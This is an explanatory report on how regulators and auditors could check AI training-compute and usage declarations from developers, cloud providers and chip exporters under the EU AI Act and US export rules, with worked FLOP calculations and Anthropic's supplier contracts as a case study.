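# Verifying AI compute and usage declarations from several providers in the same period

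## What is being declared, and why does one model generate several declarations?

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialised chips called accelerators, usually in large data centres. Governments want to know how much computing power, or compute, goes into a model, because the most capable models have so far needed the most. They also want to know how widely people use a model afterwards. A declaration is a statement to an authority or an auditor of how much compute a company used or supplied, or how much customers used a model, over a stated period. Checking a declaration involves both arithmetic and finding out who else holds records of the same activity, and for the largest models several companies hold them.

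### The parties and what they can declare

The developer is the organisation that trains the model. EU law calls it the model's "provider", which is easily confused with the compute provider, the company that rents out the hardware. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, define compute providers as firms that make computing resources available for AI development and deployment, and place them between the developer and the regulator. They reason that a compute provider already records its customers' usage to bill them and allocate machines, whereas a developer's reports about itself may be unreliable because developers have growing reasons to obscure the results. A company that mainly supplies itself, such as Meta, also counts as a compute provider. Otherwise a developer with its own data centres could avoid scrutiny by labelling its usage internal.

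Some resellers rent chips from an owner and rent them out to someone else. Others resell access to a finished model, as Amazon does with Claude, the model family of the US developer Anthropic. The authority is the public body that receives the declarations, for instance the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls on AI chips. An auditor examines the declarations and the records behind them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that BIS accredit independent auditors, because BIS has a small budget and dated technology. No such accreditation exists yet.

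These parties can declare three quantities. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train one model, and the developer would naturally declare it. It covers pre-training, in which the developer builds a model from scratch, and fine-tuning, in which someone adapts it to particular tasks. Capacity supplied is the computing capacity a compute provider made available to one customer, whatever the customer did with it. Model usage is how much people and programs used the finished model, and each seller of access can declare the usage it sold.

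These quantities differ widely. Serving a model to users (inference) also takes compute, and so does research that never leads to a product. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving customers, and an estimated $5.93 billion or more went to training, research and internal use. The company runs its compute as one shared resource and has not disclosed how it decides the split.

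### From accelerator-hours to FLOP

FLOP (floating-point operations) is the number of arithmetic steps in a computation, and FLOP/s is the number of steps per second. According to Avellar and Grunewald, an authority needs FLOP to know how much work a customer has done over a period, and FLOP/s to know how much capacity the customer has at a given moment. The two are easy to confuse. For example, Copenhagen Economics' *Compute for Gen AI* (2025), a market study for Amazon Web Services (AWS), spells out FLOP as "floating point operations per second". The mistake does little harm in a discussion of prices, but a reader of a declaration who took a rate for a yearly total would be off by a factor of about 31.5 million, the number of seconds in a year.

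Providers usually bill in accelerator-hours, one chip made available to a customer for one hour, so somebody has to convert. Avellar and Grunewald give this formula:

FLOP = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak rate that a workload achieves. Nvidia's H100 has a peak rate of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so it could perform about 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at peak. Real training runs fall well short of that. At 40% utilisation, the chip would perform about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour.

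Utilisation is the weak point in the calculation because a bill for accelerator-hours does not show it. Ten million accelerator-hours on this chip amount to 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation, 1.42 × 10^25 at 40% and 1.78 × 10^25 at 50%. Where a provider cannot measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it assume a default value or work from power consumption. Common monitoring tools also use "utilisation" to mean the share of time in which a chip was doing anything at all, so the two measures are easy to confuse.

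The peak rate also depends on the bit length of the operation, because a chip of this kind performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. US export-control rules account for this with total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length. For the chip above, TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. TPP helps officials decide which chips need a licence, but it measures only the hardware's capacity, so a verifier cannot infer from it how anyone used the chip.

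Usage is measured in different units from compute. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that the model reads or writes, while individuals can pay a fixed monthly subscription. A subscription fee is a poor measure of how much the subscriber used. Tokens are a better measure, but processing a token takes more arithmetic on a large model than on a small one, so converting a token count into FLOP requires technical facts about the model that the developer may not publish.

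### Many suppliers for one model

Using a list from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Copenhagen Economics found more than 100 companies offering compute for generative AI, with over twenty brokers and platforms listed separately. Three names (Atlas Cloud, ML Foundry and Salad) appear in both groups, so the line between provider and reseller is not sharp. The study also cites a Google Cloud survey in which 93% of organisations used more than one source of compute for generative AI. About 60% used several clouds, with or without their own machines, and 33% combined their own machines with a single cloud.

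AWS commissioned this study while competition authorities were worried about concentration, so a long list of rivals served its interests. The study also cites an estimate that the three largest clouds might account for nearly 96% of new AI projects on public clouds. The two findings are compatible, and together they imply that a verifier would find most customers at a handful of companies but would still have a hundred providers to check for the rest.

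The survey mixed developers with businesses that only use models, so the contracts of leading developers are better evidence about large training runs. Copenhagen Economics lists OpenAI as a customer of Microsoft Azure, Oracle, CoreWeave and Google Cloud. The French developer Mistral buys from four suppliers and is building its own infrastructure. It has also announced a service that will rent compute to others, which would make it both a developer and a provider.

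Anthropic's arrangements are unusually well documented. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) put its use of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at over one million, for both training and serving Claude, and announced up to 5 gigawatts of further capacity from Amazon. The same month Anthropic (2026) agreed to take several gigawatts of Google's chips, called TPUs, from 2027. In May Anthropic took over all the capacity of a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and listed further deals with Microsoft and with Fluidstack, an infrastructure company. Then in October it published a prospectus for a share offering, from which Tom's Hardware compiled nine entries:

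| Supplier | Hardware | Period | Basis of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | Five-year leases; some capacity online in 2026 | Rent |
| Google | Google TPUs | April 2026 to July 2033 | Minimum owed regardless of use |
| TPU providers, including Google | Google TPUs | Delivery 2028 to 2031 | Depends on capacity made available |
| Amazon | Trainium among other chips | May 2026 to April 2036 | Minimum owed regardless of use |
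| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Into 2029 | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | November 2026 to May 2033 | Minimum commitment |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Into 2033 | Only for delivered and accepted capacity |
| Lambda | Nvidia | Into 2034 | Not stated |
| AMD | AMD | First capacity in 2027 | No fixed dollar commitment |

The last column matters because bills are among the main records a verifier can ask for. Anthropic must pay the difference if its spending with Google falls short of the minimum, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, and similar terms apply at Amazon. An authority that converted these shortfall payments into accelerator-hours would overstate how much compute Anthropic used.

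Which company counts as the provider can also be unclear. Anthropic is moving towards arrangements in which partners provide the property and power and run the data centre day to day, while it leases the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), which summarises Fortune's reporting. The owner of the chips, the operator of the building and Anthropic could all report the same hardware, or each could leave the reporting to the others.

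Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on Amazon, Google and Nvidia hardware, but an outsider cannot tell from public statements alone whether any single model was trained with all of these suppliers, or how much of its training took place with each. Anthropic calls Amazon its primary training partner, and Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training a large system required chips in one physical location. In 2025, however, Anthropic described Project Rainier, the cluster that Amazon built to train and run Claude, as extending over several US data centres.

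The supplier's count of hours would not settle the matter either. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that most of Rainier's chips served users and that Anthropic trained on a portion of them in the evenings, pausing the runs during the day when demand rose. An Amazon engineer put the cluster's potential at 1,300 exaflops (1.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s). At 40% of that rate, the whole cluster would perform 10^25 FLOP in a little over five hours. A real training run would take longer, since only part of the cluster trains and the engineer's figure may refer to low-precision arithmetic. Still, at this scale, a model's total could change greatly depending on how the supplier classifies the work done on some evenings.

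Sales create another set of records. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through all three of the largest clouds, and more than 100,000 customers use it through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft therefore hold records of the compute they supply to Anthropic and the Claude usage they resell. Reuters reports that they are also investors in Anthropic and its competitors, so a verifier could not treat them as disinterested sources.

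Suppose an authority asked every party for statements about Claude for the second half of 2026. Anthropic would report training compute. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and SpaceXAI would report capacity, and Anthropic and the three clouds would report usage. That makes ten statements, not counting any from Nscale, Lambda or a supplier that the prospectus does not name.

### Why the total matters, and how it can go wrong

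Thresholds such as the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP of training compute apply to a model or a customer, but each provider keeps records only of its own accounts. Suppose a developer trains one model using three million accelerator-hours from each of three providers, on the chip in the example above and at 40% utilisation. Each provider would correctly record 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. The model's total would be 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above the threshold.

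Adding the suppliers' figures together would reveal the excess in this simple case. In practice, a provider records usage by customer, and a customer may train several models, or one model through several subsidiaries. The developer is best placed to match accounts to models. For example, Anthropic built its own software layer to distribute work across its different chips, so it presumably has the fullest record of which job ran where. The authority then has to rely on the developer for its total, even though it wants to check that developer's declaration. It also has to avoid counting the same chips twice or placing the same work in different reporting periods.

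A verifier has to check both that the declared figures are right and that nothing is missing. To test a figure, the verifier starts from the declaration and works back to the logs, bills and meter readings behind it. In one step of Avellar and Grunewald's proposed audit of cloud providers, for example, the provider adds up all of a customer's jobs and compares the sum with the accelerator-hours on its bills. To find an omission, the verifier has to start from a list that does not depend on the declarant and ask for the declaration matching each entry.

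Avellar and Grunewald include that second inquiry in their scheme for know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a chip exporter establishes who its customers are and who controls them. An online platform would compare the exporter's KYC reports with export licences and shipment records. It would flag any customer above a threshold who has no report, and separately flag duplicates and mismatches, such as a report for the wrong facility. Separating them is useful because an investigator can compare two documents when there is a mismatch, but has only the independent record when a report is missing.

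Rented compute has no obvious equivalent of the shipment record. A provider can check the hours its customers bought from it, but not what they bought elsewhere. For this reason, Avellar and Grunewald think audits of cloud providers would probably need a platform for providers to share information. They rate such audits as moderately effective, based on their own assessment rather than a trial.

Every entry in the table in Anthropic's prospectus could be exact, and the list would still be an incomplete account of the company's compute. Fluidstack, which Anthropic named in May as its partner in a $50 billion investment, is not among the nine. Tom's Hardware notes that the filing mentions other deals without describing them, and that Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its contracted capacity. A prospectus is written for investors, who may not need to know every supplier,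 but a verifier adding up the company's compute would need to know them all.

Hardware that a developer owns and operates is even harder to trace. In a survey by the research firm IDC, cited by Copenhagen Economics, 53% of respondents developed their AI models mainly on premises, a category that includes private clouds and rented space in shared data centres. No compute provider bills a developer for running its own chips, so an authority that relied on providers' declarations would have no second record to show that the developer had left this compute out.

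## Which rules call for these declarations, from whom and how often?

The EU AI Act covers a developer's own chips along with rented ones, because its main compute threshold applies to the whole training of a model. For the figure itself, the European Commission depends on the developer, since the Act places no reporting duty on compute providers. US export controls start from the hardware. Since 19 November 2026, sellers of advanced chips and operators of data centres outside the United States have had to establish how much capacity companies from China and other restricted countries can use. These are the duties in force in December 2026 that involve a compute figure:

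| Rule | Declarant | Unit | Trigger | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developer | FLOP, total for the model | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Developer | FLOP, training time, energy | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | Always current; supplied on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Developer | Whatever the Commission specifies | A request from the Commission | Deadline in the request |
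| US § 744.24, licence | Chip seller, or owner or operator of a data centre abroad | Aggregate TPP | Access above 12 million for restricted-country companies | Before a shipment or change of use; existing arrangements by 17 February 2027 |
| US § 744.24, exclusion for recommender systems | Supplier | Aggregate TPP, with the customer's name | Compute used only to recommend products or content | When relying on the exclusion |
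| US § 743.10 | Exporter | TPP and number of items | Licence-free shipment to a US company's site in one of five countries | Monthly |

Only the monthly shipment reports are due on a regular schedule. Every other duty begins with an event, so an authority that wanted statements from several companies covering the same half-year would have to make a special request.

### The EU AI Act's total for each model

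Article 51 of the Act, reproduced by the compliance company Prighter, covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore carries systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then run evaluations and adversarial tests, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

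The Act's recitals include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, in which one model writes material for training another, in a model's "cumulative" training compute. Generating this data looks like serving a model in a data centre's records, so a compute provider that sorted its customers' jobs into training and serving could calculate a lower training total than the law requires.

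Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification must include information showing that the model meets the threshold. The developer may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Developers notify the Commission once per model, so it learns which models have crossed the threshold but does not receive regular reports of any developer's compute.

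The documentation duty in Article 53 applies to general-purpose models of any size, and the Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model belongs in that class. Annex XI requires the technical file to give the computational resources used for training (for example, in FLOP), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The developer sends the file on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or to a national authority. Arab48 notes that open-source models can be exempt from some documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. The AI Office is therefore least likely to find a compute figure on file for an open model just under 10^25 FLOP.

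The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines (European Commission, 2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute, from the hardware or from the model's architecture. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, and the developer must keep records of its method, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. That margin covers much of the uncertainty about utilisation because, for a given number of accelerator-hours, the totals at 30% and 50% utilisation are both within 30% of the total at 40%.

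Because of the same margin, a developer near the threshold could estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith and send no notification, although the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. The margin also means that if a supplier's records imply a total 25% above the developer's, an auditor cannot conclude from that gap alone that the developer broke the guidelines.

Firms that modify someone else's model can become providers under the Act. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission assumes they do when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A firm that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it must instead use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is another general-purpose model.

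The substitute can be much stricter than the real test. Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and never published the number. A firm that knew the figure could use up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP on its modification before becoming a provider, whereas a firm that did not know it would become one at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth as much. A recital limits the modifier's duties to its own changes, so in principle the modifier's compute can be added to the original developer's without double counting. When several organisations build a model together, the coordinator typically counts as the provider, according to Freshfields.

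### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Under the Act as adopted, models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 101 caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

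The Commission obtains a compute file by making a request under Article 91. The request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

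The AI Office sent its first requests in late August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as Saturday 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives Monday 24 August, which seems more likely. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. Arab48 instead links the thirty-odd companies to safety and security, and reported in October that the Commission was still reviewing their replies. Neither account mentions training compute.

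After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). None of these accounts reports a fine or a dispute over a compute figure, so the 30% margin and the notification duty have not yet been tested publicly.

The threshold may also change, since the Commission can amend it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but not further rules on energy reporting. By April the Commission had not committed to a new figure, although experts and EU governments had called for one, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold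 a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. A higher threshold would reduce notifications but would not remove the requirement for Annex XI files.

### The US rule on remote access

Companies from China could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips, but until November 2026 they apparently could rent time on those chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop such rentals. It is an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency collects comments. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", which matters when searching the text.

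The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from restricted countries. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' total processing performance ratings. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company also counts as being from a restricted country if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one.

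The rule counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several connected sites. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the definition, under which networking infrastructure connects the sites so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". A digital connection is enough, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

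Chip sellers must also look beyond their own customers. According to National Law Review, BIS expects a seller to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the centre refuses or cannot supply enough information, the seller is legally presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. The data centre therefore has a strong commercial reason to answer, but it sends its answer to the seller, who passes it to BIS only if asked.

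To judge whether it needs a licence, a cloud operator may need to know who uses its customers' models, which is information about model usage rather than compute. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted-country company, takes part in such training or only provides that company with models.

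These duties continue after delivery. If a data centre starts giving restricted-country companies more access than permitted, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs authorisation, even if no chip has moved. Centres that already provided a "significant volume" of compute to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule does not define the phrase for this purpose.

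The new control does not cover chips inside the United States, because they have not been exported. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule, for two reasons. BIS had previously advised that export controls did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers, which Congress has not passed.

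### What reaches BIS, and what it must add up

The monthly reports come from a separate part of the same rule. That part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports each month's transactions by the first business day of the following month. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

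If a US cloud company equips a site in Malaysia, these reports will give BIS a dated inventory of the chips delivered there. They will not show how many accelerator-hours the site sold or how much training took place. But an auditor could use the inventory to work out the most compute the site could have supplied, which would help them spot a declaration above that limit.

Another exclusion comes closer to a declaration of capacity supplied. No licence is needed if a data centre provides the compute exclusively for a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products and content. But the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much aggregate TPP the customer receives and what checks the supplier made, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Katten advises companies to confirm that they can use this exclusion,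 because the rule's preamble says that operators serving such systems will need a licence after 90 days.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds the rule unclear on whether an operator must combine the access it gives to separate restricted customers. Suppose an operator provides 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Each company has access to about 7.9 million TPP, well under the limit, but together they have 15.8 million. The operator needs a licence only if BIS adds the two together. Katten recommends tracking compute by customer group, while Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says operators will need to measure it across their entire customer base. Morrison Foerster lists aggregation among the main issues on which companies should consider commenting.

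Whichever way BIS settles that point, the limit applies to a data centre or a group of linked ones. A Chinese company could rent 500 H100s from each of three unconnected operators and have access to 23.7 million TPP while each operator stayed below the limit. The rule as the law firms describe it does not require anyone to add the three rentals together.

An older control uses a share of a data centre's compute instead of a fixed amount. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now maintains that a 2023 provision has always applied where a company from a restricted country is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its total compute. A Chinese company using 300 of the 400 H100s at a small site would meet this test, despite being far below 12 million TPP. An operator therefore needs to know how much capacity each such customer can use and what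 share of the whole site that is.

### Capacity limits and cumulative thresholds

The US limit and the EU threshold apply to different conduct. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832, are just enough to exceed 12 million. With newer Nvidia hardware, 334 B200 chips or four GB300 racks would be enough.

At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year:

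758 × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

A developer using all of them to train a single model would need about 386 days to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP. Changing the number of chips and the time available gives very different results under the two rules:

| H100s and duration, at 40% utilisation | Aggregate TPP | Total FLOP | Above the US limit? | Above the EU threshold? |
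|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 for two years | 11.1 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 758 for one year | 12.0 million | 9.5 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 for 30 days | 15.8 million | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| 100,000 for three days | 1.58 billion | 1.03 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

The EU column assumes that all the work goes into one model. If the customer divided it among several models, or used it to serve users, the FLOP total would be the same but the threshold might not apply. The US column assumes that the customer is from a restricted country and that the chips are in one data centre, or in linked ones, outside the United States. It does not depend on the number of models or on how heavily the chips are used.

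Numerical precision makes conversion even harder. In 8-bit arithmetic, the same 758 chips could deliver about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP a year at the same utilisation, with no change in their TPP. A customer could therefore double the yearly total that counts towards the EU threshold without increasing its capacity under the US rule.

Checking a cumulative total also requires longer records than checking a capacity limit, because the records must go back to the start of a model's training, which can span several reporting periods.

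### Abandoned US reporting schemes

Between 2023 and early 2025 the US government was building a system to collect compute reports from both developers and cloud companies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations in total, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, which would have covered clusters that developers owned themselves.

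In September 2024, BIS proposed making the reporting quarterly and extending it to activities planned for the following six months as well as current ones. In January 2024, the Commerce Department, of which BIS is part, had proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before either proposal became final. The cloud proposal also relied on a 2021 order, so it kept part of its legal basis, but the November 2026 rule works through chip exports instead.

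Even together, the two proposals would have allowed little cross-checking, because US developers would have filed the quarterly reports while the cloud companies would have reported on foreign customers. If a US developer rented from three US clouds, the department would have received the developer's report but nothing from the cloud companies to check it against.

A scheme for data centres abroad did become law in October 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a status for approved data centres in specified countries. These data centres could receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment, on conditions that included semi-annual reports to the bureau. By August 2026, some companies with this status could also place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power, in aggregate TPP, outside a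 group of listed countries, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile. That total had to include chips owned by a company's parents and subsidiaries as well as its own. The November rule abolished both the status and the reports.

The same rule formally withdrew the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule. BIS issued the framework in January 2025, announced in May that it would not enforce it, and never enforced it. According to National Law Review, the framework would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence. Because the allowance applied to each customer, someone would have had to add up a customer's purchases from different exporters.

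### State laws, Malaysia and usage figures

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The duties include publishing safety frameworks and transparency reports, reporting serious incidents, and sending the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. Developers have to know whether they have passed 10^26 operations, but none of these documents has to contain a compute figure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the California law as a result of amendments and does not require a compute figure either.

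Malaysia plans a disclosure of chip imports and power use. Both figures would help an auditor estimate how much compute the country's data centres could have supplied, though neither measures compute directly.

Fewer rules cover usage than compute. The EU AI Act's criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk include its market impact, which the Act presumes to be large once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Act does not require developers to report that number regularly. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months, and OpenAI has done so for ChatGPT's search function. Such a count covers one service and does not measure tokens or include customers who use the same model through a cloud company.

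No authority is publicly known to reconcile reports from several compute providers, with one another or with a developer's total. The AI Office could use Article 91 to ask a developer for its suppliers' invoices and logs, but the article applies only to providers of models. The Office could therefore ask Amazon or Oracle about their own models, but not about the compute they supply to Anthropic or OpenAI. BIS will receive monthly reports from many exporters, often naming the same recipients, and could add them up by ultimate parent. It would then have a total for chips delivered to certain sites in five countries, but nothing from developers to compare it with.

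## How can a single compute declaration be checked?

An auditor can test a developer's declaration even when no other company has reported on the same model. The Commission's guidelines give two methods for estimating compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model. The methods rely on different facts, so a developer that understated its total would have to alter both sets of facts to make the estimates agree. The auditor can also compare the declaration with the compute provider's records, or repeat a small part of the training.

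### Two estimates of the same training run

The hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips, their time in use, their peak rate and their utilisation, as the conversion from accelerator-hours does.

The parameter-based estimate requires no information about the hardware. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that the developer adjusts during training. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the formula is:

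Training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains where the 6 comes from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

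6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more than the simple formula, which leaves out some of the extra computation that long texts require. Erben and colleagues consider the simple formula good enough in most cases.

The hardware-based estimate starts from the 16,384 H100 chips that Meta used. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, they would perform about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s and take about 68 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor would expect the training logs to show roughly that duration. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives 54 days, but that period covers only part of the run. An auditor who mistook it for the whole run would estimate 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a fifth too low.

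Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates and rely mainly on the hardware-based one. It works for any training method, and chip counts and running times are usually less sensitive than a model's design and the size of its training data. However, it cannot separate different kinds of work on the same chips.

### Why honest estimates differ

Recomputation is a common reason why declared compute differs from the number of operations that chips performed. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Both figures can be correct, because the lower one counts only the operations that the model's design requires. Utilisation figures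 are ambiguous in the same way, because developers often quote "model FLOP utilisation", which leaves out repeated operations, while a chip's counters include them.

Numerical precision affects only the hardware-based estimate. A run that mixes 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic has no single peak rate, so the developer has to use the peak rate that applies to each phase. If jobs with different precisions share a chip, Erben and colleagues would apply the peak rate of the lowest precision to all of them, even though this may overstate the total.

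In a sparse model, such as a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the parameter-based estimate should include only those. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, an auditor who entered the larger number would overstate its compute fifteenfold.

Failed runs and abandoned experiments appear on a provider's bill but not in a parameter-based estimate of the final model. Hardware breakdowns matter much less. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, yet Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation by only about 1%.

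The differences can be largest when a model generates its own training data. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. An estimate that covered only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Developers now train language models similarly, with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, used about 20% of its training compute after pre-training.

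The compute used to generate synthetic data with a separate model is also hard to count. A developer may generate ten answers or a hundred and keep only the best one, so the compute behind each training example can vary tenfold. If the developer buys the answers from another company, it may not know how much compute they took.

### The dispute over what to count

Better measurement would not remove all these differences, because experts disagree about what a declaration should include. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published guidelines in 2024. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), the Forum would count only end-to-end training and exclude recomputation and "discarded branches", the experiments and versions that did not become part of the final model.

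Casper and colleagues consider these exclusions loopholes. They would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, because developers often train several versions and choose the best, and the rejected versions contribute to the result. They also point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training R1, the stronger model that V3 had learned from.

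The choice of rule can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. A project might use 8 × 10^24 FLOP in the final run, 2 × 10^24 in recomputation and 4 × 10^24 in discarded branches. The Forum's approach counts only the final run, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, while the broader rule counts all three and puts the total above it, at 1.4 × 10^25.

Like the Forum, Erben and colleagues would exclude discarded branches, which they see as contributing more to research in general than to one model. They would count compute used to generate material that depends on the current state of the model in training, such as AlphaGo Zero's moves, but not synthetic data that could train any model. They acknowledge that excluding such synthetic data is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, whose recitals name synthetic data generation. They would also let developers leave out minor techniques that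 together use less than 20% of the total compute.

The two groups' positions are reversed on safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from training data, so that developers aren't discouraged from doing it. Erben and colleagues oppose exempting safety training because it can also make a model more capable.

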